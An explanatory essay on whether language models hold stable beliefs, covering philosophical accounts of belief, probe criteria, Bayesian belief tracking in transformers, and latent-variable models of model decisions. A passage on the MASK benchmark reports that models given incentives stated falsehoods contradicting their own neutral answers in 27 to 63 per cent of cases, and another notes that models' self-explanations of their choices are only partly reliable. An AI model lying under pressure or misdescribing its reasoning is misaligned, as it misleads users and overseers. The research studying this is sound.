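# Do language models hold stable beliefs?

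## What would it mean for a language model to believe something?

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. People who use them tend to explain their outputs by what the model thinks or believes, for example that it thinks a file is in another folder or believes a patient is ill. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such explanations are figures of speech or descriptions that could be right or wrong. One proposal treats them as testable descriptions. On this proposal, a model's knowledge consists of *belief states*, which are hidden quantities, usually probabilities, that each explain many of the model's outputs. Anyone who had worked out a model's belief state on a question could then predict what the model will say and do when the same question comes up in different words or during another task.

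The proposal raises two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether anyone can measure such a state. The second is whether the state persists when it should and changes when the evidence requires it. Neither question depends on whether models are conscious.

### From a prompt to an answer

A model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *context* is all the text available to it when it produces its next output, including the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, and any pasted documents. Suppose the context ends with "The capital of France is". *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, so the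 vector at "is" can take in information from "capital" and "France". A small neural network then processes the vector at each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the running vector at that position, called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Paris" should get a high probability and "banana" a very low one.

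To write a reply, software repeatedly runs the model, draws a token according to the model's next-token probabilities and appends it to the context. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 will appear in about 65 of 100 tries.

A model contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. *Weights* are set during training. In pre-training, an algorithm runs the model over a vast amount of text and slightly adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more likely. In fine-tuning, the weights are adjusted further to favor replies that human or automated raters prefer. After release, the weights normally stay fixed. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes as it processes a particular context, including the residual stream. An *instance* is a model's weights and one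 particular context. Anything a model retains about France between conversations must therefore be stored in its weights. When it answers "Paris" on a given occasion, whatever leads to that answer must act through the activations.

### One fact, four prompts

Take the statement that Paris is the capital of France, and four ways of asking a model about it:

- the plain question: which city is the capital of France?
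- the denial: is it true or false that Paris is not the capital of France?
- the number: how probable is it, from 0 to 1, that Paris is the capital of France?
- the journey: how does one get by train from Marseille to the French capital?

The journey example is adapted from *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which treats a model's relying on a fact when nobody has asked about it as a sign of belief.

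A model that answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of France has given only weak evidence of believing anything. The answer may be due to chance, because software draws the tokens at random. Always picking the most likely token doesn't solve the problem. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inside-Out* that this can produce a wrong answer even when the model gives a right one more probability overall. The question, or one very like it, also probably occurs many times in the training text, so a model could answer it by rote and still fail to reject the statement that Paris is not the capital. Finally, the answer depends on the role the model is playing. If the context calls for a schoolboy who gets every capital wrong, a good model answers "Lyon", but that doesn't show that its belief has changed.

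Last, a model under pressure may be unwilling to say what it would say otherwise. Ren and colleagues built 1,500 scenarios that give a model some incentive to state a falsehood, and also asked about the same facts neutrally. The ten models in their main table, none newer than early 2025 and all since overtaken, contradicted their own neutral answers in 27 to 63 per cent of cases. To establish what a model believed, the researchers asked the neutral question three times, added two indirect questions when the answer was yes or no, and counted a belief only if the replies agreed. Otherwise they recorded "no belief". This definition is sensible for a study of lying, but less useful for finding out whether beliefs are stable, because it excludes the unstable cases from the count.

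### Answers, facts and degrees of belief

A *true answer* is a single output that matches the world. A model can produce one by luck, or because an earlier sentence in the context revealed the answer. A *stored fact* is information in the weights that some method can extract. A model can have a stored fact without producing the true answer.

Gekhman and colleagues tried to measure that gap. They asked three small open models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which label released a record, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They then scored how often a right answer ranked above a wrong one, first using only the probabilities the model assigns to text, then using a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. The classifier did better in every model, by 40 per cent on average, with improvements ranging from 14 per cent in one model to 57 per cent in another.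 For 9 per cent of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never gave that answer in 1,000 attempts. The researchers had trained the classifier on other questions, so it can't have supplied the facts itself. It could still be detecting plausibility instead of truth, which is a concern with all such methods.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and reports that letting a model think before answering recovers 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that it encodes but doesn't directly know. So a wrong answer is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact.

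A *degree of belief* is how likely an agent takes a statement to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Next-token probabilities measure how text tends to continue, so a model's degree of belief can't be read directly from them. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and spread the rest over "a", "located" and "one", all of which can begin true sentences. A *stated belief* is the answer a model gives when someone asks what it believes or how probable something is, and the number prompt produces one. A model might have a degree of belief near 1 that Paris is the capital and still state 0.7 if the context is full of cautious estimates and another would fit the pattern.

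### Two accounts of belief

Philosophers of mind have two main answers to the question of which of these things is the belief. The first, *interpretationism*, attributes beliefs on the basis of behaviour. In a recent formulation by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, which Smolin and Wilder (2026) cite in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The view goes back to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. It requires no particular internal state and no consciousness, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*.

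An interpreter has to work out a model's beliefs and desires together. If the model in the journey prompt wants to help the traveller, its directions to Paris suggest that it believes Paris is the capital, but if it wants to mislead the traveller, the same directions suggest the opposite. Several pairs of beliefs and desires always fit a single reply.

Interpretationism also attributes beliefs readily. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes a pure version, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough, from a supplemented one that adds background conditions. It notes that some pure versions might imply that a thermometer has beliefs and desires. An interpretationist can reply that attributing a belief to the thermometer adds nothing to a plain physical account of it, but nobody has a plain account of a language model that is short enough to use.

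Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, start from Eric Schwitzgebel's view that belief is a stable pattern in what a system says and does, which is closely related to interpretationism. They had eight configurations of fairly small models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. A simple regression, fitted to earlier choices, correctly predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems. But the attribute a model named as most important was the decisive one in the regression only 61 per cent of the time. This suggests that the models' choices follow a pattern, but that their own accounts of it are only partly reliable. However, the regression measures priorities, which are closer to desires than to beliefs about facts.

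According to *representationalism*, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, to believe that Paris is the capital of France is to be in an internal state that represents Paris as the capital and plays the right part in producing behaviour. *AI Wellbeing* quotes Schwitzgebel's estimate that probably most contemporary philosophers of mind hold some form of this view. For a model to have this belief, something in its activations must represent the fact and help cause the model to answer "Paris" when asked for the capital, call the denial false, give the claim a high probability, and choose a train to Paris when planning a trip to the capital.

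The two accounts can disagree about the same machine. A program could answer every possible question by looking up a separate memorised reply, with all the replies consistent with one another. A pure interpretationist has to say that this program has beliefs, while a representationalist finds no single state that produces the replies. A model could also have an internal state that tracks the truth perfectly but has no effect on its output.

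Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to study a model's internal states, for practical reasons. Nobody can pay a model for honest forecasts, as economists pay people, and in 2024 they thought models' behaviour was too limited to reconstruct beliefs from. But researchers can inspect and alter every number in the network and restart it from the same state as often as they like. The objection about limited behaviour is weaker now. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe coding agents that split a goal into subgoals, write and debug code across many files and revise the plan when it fails, which gives an interpreter far more evidence. They still judge that instability is potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a slight change in the question produces very different behaviour, it becomes hard to say which beliefs the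 behaviour expresses. Instability is a problem for representationalists too, because it is doubtful that a state is a belief if it guides behaviour under one prompt but not under the next.

### The case against the word

Some critics would rather not describe language models as believing things. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that philosophically loaded words such as "knows" and "believes" make these systems look more like people than they are. He argues that a bare model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further, arguing that words have literal meaning only if certain kinds of intention lie behind them, and that models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that answers "Paris" when asked for the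 capital of France has not asserted anything.

A more empirical objection is that when a model succeeds on one version of a task but fails on a trivial variant, we have grounds to doubt that it had the ability in the first place. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare this to a student who does very well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but scores at chance on everybody else's. The tutor will start to suspect cheating or memorised answers.

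Herrmann and Levinstein answer the sequence-prediction argument by distinguishing what a system is trained to do from how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce. Training a model to predict text might likewise reward it for tracking the truth. We can't determine from the training objective alone whether it does.

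Grzankowski and colleagues answer the argument from failure by distinguishing competence from performance. Models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", but a model receives the word as a few chunks rather than as individual letters, so the mistake seems to be more about perceiving the word than about counting. People also routinely judge a conjunction more likely than one of its parts, and nobody infers that they can't handle probability at all. Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that belief is a fairly undemanding notion, so we may follow ordinary practice and attribute beliefs to models until we find a reason not to, whereas attributing consciousness calls for much more caution. Their reply is fair, but if a defender can attribute every failure to performance, no evidence could count against the claim that models have beliefs.

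Jessica Hullman's comic dialogue *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (January 2026) illustrates the resulting stalemate. A speaker replaces "beliefs" with "subjective distributions" and eventually with "pseudo-probability vectors", but the audience objects to each term. The speaker's best defence is that human beliefs also shift with the method of asking and often fail to explain what people decide. A commenter on the post objected that "belief", unlike the technical substitutes, encourages the public to mistake the machine for a person.

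Smolin and Wilder suggest a way to test the claim that a model believes something. Researchers would treat the belief as a *latent variable*, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that is inferred from the observations it helps to predict. They would infer it from a model's replies to some prompts, then use it to predict the model's replies to others. If an observer can use the number inferred from the plain question, the denial and the stated probability to predict where the train will go, the word "belief" is useful. If not, the critics were right about that model and that subject. No amount of successful prediction would answer Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because their argument concerns meaning.

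### Four criteria for a belief inside a model

Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria for the internal version of the claim, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The criteria apply to a candidate representation together with a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property such as truth from the model's activations. The representation might be, for example, a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate.

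*Accuracy* requires the beliefs a probe finds to be mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer. We attribute beliefs to models to explain why they do so well, and a mostly wrong representation can't explain that. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead of true ones, but decided that reasonableness is too hard to test. But suppose a model were trained on a library in which every book gives Lyon as the capital of France and gets thousands of other facts wrong in a consistent way. The model might answer all four prompts consistently, represent truth the same way throughout, and still name Lyon as the capital. It would fail only the accuracy requirement, and many people would still say that it believes something.

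*Coherence* requires a method's readings to be logically consistent, follow the rules of probability, and be the same for sentences that mean the same thing. A method that works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and". Suppose a probe gives 0.95 for "Paris is the capital of France" and 0.30 for "Paris is not the capital of France". If readings above one half count as "true", the probe classifies both sentences correctly. The same pattern could also hold in every subject and influence the model's replies. But the two readings are still incoherent, because they add up to 1.25 instead of 1.

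*Uniformity* requires a model to represent truth the same way across subjects. A model might mark true statements about cities by moving in one direction in activation space, and true statements about numbers by moving in the opposite direction. Within each subject the readings could be accurate, coherent and influential, yet a probe trained on cities would get the numbers backwards. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion serves the observer more than the model, and that better tools could reveal a uniformity that current ones miss. The criterion matters because the beliefs most worth reading are about questions nobody can answer yet, so there are no known answers on which to train a probe.

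The fourth criterion is *use*: the model must draw on the representation, as one draws on a belief, when it works out what to say. The natural test is to alter the representation and see whether the output changes. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. If we shift the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should recommend the newspaper instead of the umbrella. If a probe reads truth accurately, coherently and in every subject, but shifting the activations along its direction never alters a reply, then the probe has found a by-product that the model doesn't use. The test is harder to run outside simple cases like this one, because a model that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive both benefit from true beliefs but will behave quite differently.

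No single criterion is enough, because other properties can coincide with truth. On nearly any list of statements that researchers can label with confidence, the true statements are also the ones that most Westerners believe and that anyone can check online. A representation of either property could seem accurate, and both properties are consistent enough to pass some tests of coherence. Early probes that did well on plain statements failed when Levinstein and Herrmann added the word "not" to them.

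### What stability requires

All of this concerns a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein say little about change over time, because they consider both the philosophy and the measurements less settled, but they do give the standard rule. If an agent's degrees of belief are P₀ and the strongest thing it then learns is E, its new degree of belief in any statement S should be P₁(S) = P₀(S | E), the old probability of S given E. A belief that follows this rule is stable in a particular sense, which has three requirements.

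The degree of belief should be *the same under rewording*. The plain question and any paraphrase of it should give the same number, and the denial should give one minus that number. It should be *unmoved by irrelevant context*. An onion soup recipe earlier in the conversation, or a user's remark that Lyon is prettier, should not change the model's degree of belief that Paris is the capital of France. It should also be *responsive to evidence*. Suppose a model starts with a degree of belief of 0.99 that Paris is the capital, then reads an official-looking notice that the capital has moved. If such a notice is 50 times more likely to exist when the capital has moved than when it hasn't, the odds on Paris fall from 99:1 to 99:50. The degree of belief should then drop to about 0.66, rather than stay at 0.99 or fall to 0.05.

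These demands can conflict, so a test of only one can mislead. A model that ignored its context entirely would pass a test of whether it disregards irrelevant context, but fail a test of whether it responds to evidence. The results also depend on what counts as evidence. A user's word is good evidence of their own shoe size, but very weak evidence that the capital of France is Lyon. Ren and colleagues excluded prompts that claimed new evidence or presented a well-researched thesis, because a model that changed its answer after such a prompt might be updating its belief instead of lying.

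The philosopher Grace Helton argues that having beliefs requires being able to revise them in response to evidence. As Goldstein and Levinstein summarise her argument, believers are obliged to revise a belief when there is strong evidence against it, and nobody is obliged to do what they can't, so whatever cannot revise does not believe. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this doesn't rule out models with fixed weights, because a model can learn from its context without changing its weights, so the states in its activations can respond to the notice about Lyon. The change lasts only as long as the context. In a new conversation without the notice, the same weights will produce "Paris" again. Whether that is a lapse depends on whether the belief belonged to the weights or to the instance that had read the notice.

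## Why would predicting text lead a model to form belief states?

Reading text doesn't change a model's weights, so training and reading must contribute different things to what it believes. During training, a model can learn how hidden facts affect text, for example that angry customers write short sentences. When it then reads a customer's email, it still has to work out whether that customer is angry. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) treat these as two separate inferences in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A predictor first learns the hidden structure that generates the data, then infers from the text so far what state that structure is in.

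Text depends on its topic, its author, and events that the author may never mention. Someone who knew all of these could predict the next word better than someone who didn't. Without that knowledge, the best strategy is to give each possibility a probability, predict the next word under each, and average the predictions, weighted by probability. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) describes optimal prediction in these terms. Each new word is evidence about the hidden facts, so the probabilities should change as the text goes on. Training that rewards only good next-token predictions should therefore favour models that keep track of something like degrees of belief.

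### A source with two hidden states

The standard simple case is a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves at random between unobserved states and emits a symbol at each step. Its next state depends only on its current state.

Suppose the process has two states, A and B, and switches between them with probability 0.1 at each step. It emits "0" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and otherwise emits "1". An observer who knows all this, but not the starting state, begins with a 0.5 degree of belief that the process is in A.

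The first symbol is "0", which is more common in A. By Bayes' rule, the belief in A rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.727.

The process may switch before it emits again, so the belief that A will emit the next symbol is a little lower: 0.727 × 0.9 + 0.273 × 0.1 = 0.682. If that symbol turns out to be "1", the belief in A falls to

(0.682 × 0.2) / (0.682 × 0.2 + 0.318 × 0.7) = 0.380.

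Each belief determines a prediction. If *b* is the strength of the belief that A will emit the next symbol, the probability of "0" is 0.8*b* + 0.3(1 − *b*).

| Symbols so far | Belief in A after the last symbol | Belief that A emits the next one | Probability that the next one is "0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.500 | 0.550 |
| 0 | 0.727 | 0.682 | 0.641 |
| 0, 1 | 0.380 | 0.404 | 0.502 |
| 1, 0 | 0.506 | 0.505 | 0.553 |

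The last two rows contain the same symbols in a different order and lead to different predictions, because the more recent symbol is stronger evidence about the current state. A model that only counted zeros and ones would do worse. The observer also never becomes certain. However long a run of zeros lasts, the belief that A will emit the next symbol stays below 0.851, because the process could have just switched.

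Shai and colleagues give the rule for any number of states. The current beliefs are a row of probabilities η. For each symbol *x*, the table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of emitting *x* and moving to each state, from each starting state. The new beliefs after *x* are η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**), where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of *x* under the old beliefs. The rule combines both steps of the example, taking the belief in A from 0.5 to 0.682.

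### What a good predictor has to keep

Hong (2026), in *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models*, proved that if a model's internal state doesn't determine the best possible next-token probabilities, the model can't reach the lowest possible loss, however predictions are read from that state. The excess loss is the average divergence between the best possible prediction and the best one the state allows. In the two-state example, a model that forgot the first symbol would always give "0" a probability of 0.55 as the second symbol, which would raise its loss by about 0.03 bits on average. A model trained on a lot of text can still learn to avoid a loss that small, but if its capacity is limited, it might do better to use that capacity for something else.

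The same mathematics does not determine how the model represents the belief. Any invertible linear change to the internal state gives the same predictions if the final layer changes to match. So the number 0.682 need not appear anywhere in the activations, and researchers looking for the belief first have to find the right map from the activations to the belief.

A model may also need to keep information that doesn't help it predict the next token but will help it predict later ones. Suppose a source emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor that discarded it could not predict the third. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so it need not carry everything forward in one vector. Shai and colleagues note that the relevant theorem applies to recurrent networks, which do have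 to carry everything forward, and that its implications for transformers are much less obvious.

### Beliefs in small transformers

In 2024, researchers tested the idea on transformers trained on hidden Markov models. The main experiment used a source with three hidden states and three symbols. A belief about this source assigns a probability to each state, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs that can arise for this source form a fractal in the triangle. The researchers ran every possible input through the trained network and calculated the correct belief for each. They then used linear regression to look for a map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the three probabilities.

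The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals by itself. For the source whose third bit depends on the first two, distances between activations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network had kept more information than it needed to predict the next symbol, though the pattern appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers.

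These sources had between three and five states, and the researchers didn't test how the network arrived at its beliefs. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) examined how this happens in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*. They trained 45 tiny transformers on groups of three tokens in random order, one for a cause and two for its effects. The cause was either plus or minus, and each effect matched it with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.8, seeing one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 that the cause has the same sign. Two effects that agree give odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94, and two that disagree cancel out.

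The three families of tokens had different probabilities and no tokens in common. In one family, the networks were never trained to predict the cause from both effects. They still did far better on that task than a random baseline, although their error was about ten times their overall average. Altering the belief inside the network also changed its predictions in the way Bayes' rule requires. These results suggest that the networks had learned a general way of combining evidence, because they could not have memorised answers that were missing from their training.

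Ordinary text depends on many hidden facts at once, and no model has enough numbers to store a probability for every combination of them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a source with five independent hidden factors. Tracking the combinations would take 242 dimensions of activation space, but tracking each factor separately takes only 10. The trained networks used about 11, with a nearly separate subspace for each factor. The researchers then added noise that made beliefs about the factors depend on one another, so that separate tracking lost information. The networks still began with separate beliefs, and added dimensions only later in training when the noise was strong. If large models also tend to track factors separately, that could be one reason their beliefs about related questions conflict.

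### A belief about a mean and a spread

These experiments all used networks trained from scratch on an artificial source. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) instead used an existing language model, the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They gave it long strings of whole numbers between 0 and 999, drawn from a bell curve, and looked at the probability it gave each possible next number. After about 100 numbers, its predictions had roughly the right mean and spread. That many numbers don't yet form a clear bell shape, so the model seems to start out biased toward that shape.

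When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations lay along a smooth curve instead of a straight line. Varying the spread produced a second curve. A probe trained to distinguish two neighbouring means worked less and less well on pairs further along the curve, so a researcher who fits a single direction to the belief will read it correctly only over part of its range.

The obvious way to move the model's belief from a mean of 300 to one of 500 is to add half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. This moved the predictions to around 500 but made their spread much too wide, whereas moving the activations along the curve kept the spread close to its original value. Trying to change one belief can therefore change another by accident. The researchers compared the two methods in the last layer, which feeds directly into the output, so the result is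 better evidence about the shape of the belief than about how earlier layers use it.

They also changed the source's mean from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers. The model's predicted mean moved quickly to the new value. Its predicted spread widened at first, consistent with uncertainty about the source, and took about 300 tokens to settle. An ideal observer who assumed that the source never changes would average all the numbers and, 300 numbers after the switch, would put the mean at only about 392. The model doesn't match that observer, but the observer's assumption suits text poorly, because text often changes topic or speaker. After several switches back and forth, the model adapted faster, as would an observer who had learned to expect them.

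### Eight states hidden in ordinary text

Strings of random numbers are very different from English. But nobody can write down the hidden states of English, so there is no correct belief to compare a model's with. Jerpelea (2026) got around this in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* by adding a hidden state to otherwise ordinary text.

The text came from a "teacher" model, Gemma-2-2B. At every token, Jerpelea steered the teacher by adding one of eight unrelated vectors to its activations, which slightly changed the words it chose. The choice of vector followed a hidden Markov model with eight states arranged in a ring. At each token, the process stayed in the same state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring states. Jerpelea generated 400,000 documents of 256 tokens each and trained a new 110-million-parameter "student" model on the text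 alone.

An ideal observer who knows the ring and how the teacher writes in each state can calculate the correct belief at each token. The state this observer considers most probable is the true one 76.2 per cent of the time. A linear map from the student's activations identified the true state 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. The map accounted for about half of the variation in the ideal observer's beliefs (R² = 0.49).

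Most of this success doesn't depend on the student having learned which states follow which. Jerpelea trained a second student on text that used the same eight vectors but could jump from one state to any other, not only to its neighbours. On the original documents, this student reached an R² of 0.41 and an accuracy of 52 per cent. It could recognise the eight styles because it had seen them in training, even though it didn't know about the ring. The remaining difference of 0.08 is better evidence for belief updating, because it disappeared in the part of each document before the first switch, where knowing the ring doesn't help.

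The first student had also learned something about the order of the states in the ring. Jerpelea averaged its activations for each state, using only tokens from before the first switch so that traces of a previous state couldn't create the pattern. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight states in a ring, the true arrangement fitted these averages best. In the two control students, one of which had learned from unsteered text, it ranked somewhere in the middle. Jerpelea didn't alter the student's activations to see whether its predictions changed, so the study doesn't show that the student uses these beliefs.

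The experiment also can't show which hidden states a model tracks when nobody has planted any. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the larger Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity might represent a belief over three or more possibilities. On at least one test, five of the 13 candidates predicted the next token better as a mixture than any of their individual features did. Only one of the five had clear enough labels for a steering test, and it scored 0.419, compared with 0.358 for the best group of randomly chosen features. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. All five candidates seemed to concern grammar, such as whether a passage was in the first, second or third person.

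In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) chose their hidden variables in advance. They had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and asked it after each sentence how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Its ratings rose and fell with the plot. Linear probes could predict the ratings from the model's activations when it had read the story without the question. Steering the model towards sadness raised its ratings for sadness, but also for anger. These representations change with the evidence and affect what the model says, so they are beliefs in the sense of the two-state example, though only beliefs about a story.

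### From the source of a text to the world

A belief about what kind of source produced a text is different from a belief that a statement is true. Suppose a list of capitals comes either from an atlas, which gives the right capital 99 per cent of the time, or from a schoolboy, who gives it 5 per cent of the time. If the two are equally likely, the probability that the list will give Paris for France is 0.52. If the first entry then gives Milan as the capital of Italy, the odds that the schoolboy wrote the list rise to 95 to 1, and the probability that it will give Paris for France falls to 0.06. A perfect predictor would make this change without becoming any less sure that Paris is the capital of France.

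Something similar happens in a real model. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B on completing factual sentences about which language a person speaks. The model gave the right answer a probability 4.55 times lower when two false sentences came first than when two true ones did. A researcher who used these probabilities to measure the model's degree of belief would conclude that its beliefs about the facts had changed, when it may only have changed its estimate of the source's reliability.

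The schoolboy also shows why a predictor might need to represent the truth. He avoids naming the correct capital, so predicting his answers well requires information about which capital that is. Many sources depend on the same facts as well. Atlases, train timetables and novels all mention Paris in ways that make sense if it is the capital, so a model can save capacity by storing that fact once and using it to predict all of them.

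Ravfogel and colleagues propose a further reason for a model to represent truth. If false statements tend to occur together, then noticing one helps to predict the next. They trained small transformers on pairs of facts that were either both correct or both random. The networks memorised the correct facts within about 1,000 training batches. After about 7,500, they began to mark true and false statements differently in their activations, and became less confident in the memorised answer when the first statement was false. So a representation that separates true from false can arise from prediction alone. (Whether such representations in large models deserve to be called beliefs is a matter for the work on truth probes.)

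This argument has two weaknesses. First, the evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text comes from news articles in which annotators marked whether events had happened. A true report that a strike did not take place counts as "false" under this scheme, so the figures are weak evidence of how often false statements occur together. Second, "true" in the experiment means the most common answer in the training data. A network trained on books that usually give Lyon as the answer would mark Paris as false.

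Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, used training text in which every mathematics problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so that correct solutions were no more frequent than wrong ones. Krestnikov compared the probability that the trained model gave to the correct solution with the total it gave to all the wrong ones that could have appeared. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution a probability of 50 per cent.

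When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, put 59 per cent on the correct solution. Three smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, even the largest model put only 48.8 per cent on the correct solution. Krestnikov's original explanation was that a correct method applies to every problem, whereas random errors have to be memorised one by one, but a consistent false rule is as easy to learn as the correct one. Two experiments designed to confirm this explanation failed to do so. The models did, however, prefer the correct solution to one false rule that affected only the first multiplication in a problem.

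These models are small, and a falsehood about the world is harder to keep consistent than one about invented arithmetic. If Lyon were the capital of France, the ministries, embassies and train lines would be in different places, so a text that got only the capital wrong would conflict with thousands of others. A model that learned those connections could use them to favor Paris. But when a falsehood is widespread and few of its consequences appear in text, predicting text doesn't require a model to mark it as false.

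## Can one hidden number predict a model's answers and decisions?

Smolin and Wilder work only from a model's outputs. For each case, they infer a hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, from some of the model's responses and use it to predict the others. They interpret *z* as the model's degree of belief in one statement, for example that a patient has chronic kidney disease. They use only outputs because, with a commercial model that advises doctors, the activations are usually unavailable and nobody knows the correct belief. Researchers who train a small transformer on an artificial source have both, so they can search the activations for the correct belief at every step.

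Psychologists have long measured people's abilities in this way. *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations* (Wermuth and Marchetti, 2013) gives the example of working memory in children. Memory capacity can't be observed directly, so a psychologist asks each child to repeat several strings of numbers backwards. Children with a higher capacity should do better on every string, so a child's results on some strings help predict their results on the rest. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the cases correspond to the children and the prompts to the strings.

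### From a belief to a decision

Suppose prompt *j* asks a model to choose between acting, for example by screening a patient, and not acting. Smolin and Wilder assume that the chance of acting depends on *z* as follows:

logit Pr(*aⱼ* = 1) = *αⱼ* + *βⱼ* logit *z*, with *βⱼ* > 0.

Here *aⱼ* = 1 means the model acts, and the logit of a probability *p* is its log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The number *βⱼ* determines how sharply the choice depends on the belief. The model's *decision threshold* is the value of *z* at which it acts half the time, which occurs when logit *z* = −*αⱼ*/*βⱼ*.

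One of the study's domains is Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to vote out a few werewolves hidden among them. In one game, the model is given the transcript as a player called Alex would see it. Two of the six other living players are werewolves, so before any useful discussion each has a one in three chance of being one. The instruction in one prompt is to vote against Jamie if the probability that Jamie is a werewolf is at least 33.3 per cent. Suppose the model's threshold really is one third and the discussion has raised *z* to 0.5. The odds that Jamie is a werewolf are then 1 to 1, twice the threshold odds of 1 to 2. In the equation, the odds of a vote against Jamie are this ratio raised to the power *β*. They are 16 to 1 (a chance of 0.94) if *β* is 4, but only 2 to 1 (a chance of 0.67) if *β* is 1.

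| Belief *z* that Jamie is a werewolf | Chance of a vote against Jamie if *β* = 1 | Chance if *β* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | over 0.999 |

When a prompt asks for a probability, Smolin and Wilder assume that the model's answer follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

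*aⱼ* ~ Beta(*zφ*, (1 − *z*)*φ*).

The average answer is *z*, and *φ* determines how closely the answers cluster around it. If *z* is 0.5, their standard deviation is 0.10 when *φ* is 24 and 0.05 when *φ* is 99. This equation sets the scale of *z*, because without it the researchers could stretch or squeeze *z* and get the same predictions about decisions.

To infer *z*, they run these equations backwards with Bayes' rule. Suppose, for simplicity, that *z* is either 0.2 or 0.5, and that the two are equally likely. If *β* is 4 and the model votes against Jamie at the one-third threshold, the odds that *z* is 0.5 rise to 16 to 1. That vote also raises the predicted probability that the model will vote against Jamie at a 20 per cent threshold, from 0.75 to 0.97.

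In the study, *z* can take any value. Smolin and Wilder use about two thirds of the cases to estimate *α*, *β*, *φ* and how common each value of *z* is. Then they keep these estimates fixed and predict responses in cases they didn't use for fitting.

### Why one number could fail

A single number can encode any behaviour if nothing restricts how the outputs depend on it. For example, its first decimal place could encode the answer to the first prompt, its second decimal place the answer to the second prompt, and so on. Smolin and Wilder impose two restrictions, conditional independence and monotonicity.

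*Conditional independence* means that once *z* is known, the response to one prompt doesn't help predict the response to another. This condition alone doesn't rule out the decimal trick, because a number that encodes every answer leaves nothing to predict. Wermuth and Marchetti repeat an old warning that a model assuming conditional independence can never be proved false if its hidden variable has enough levels.

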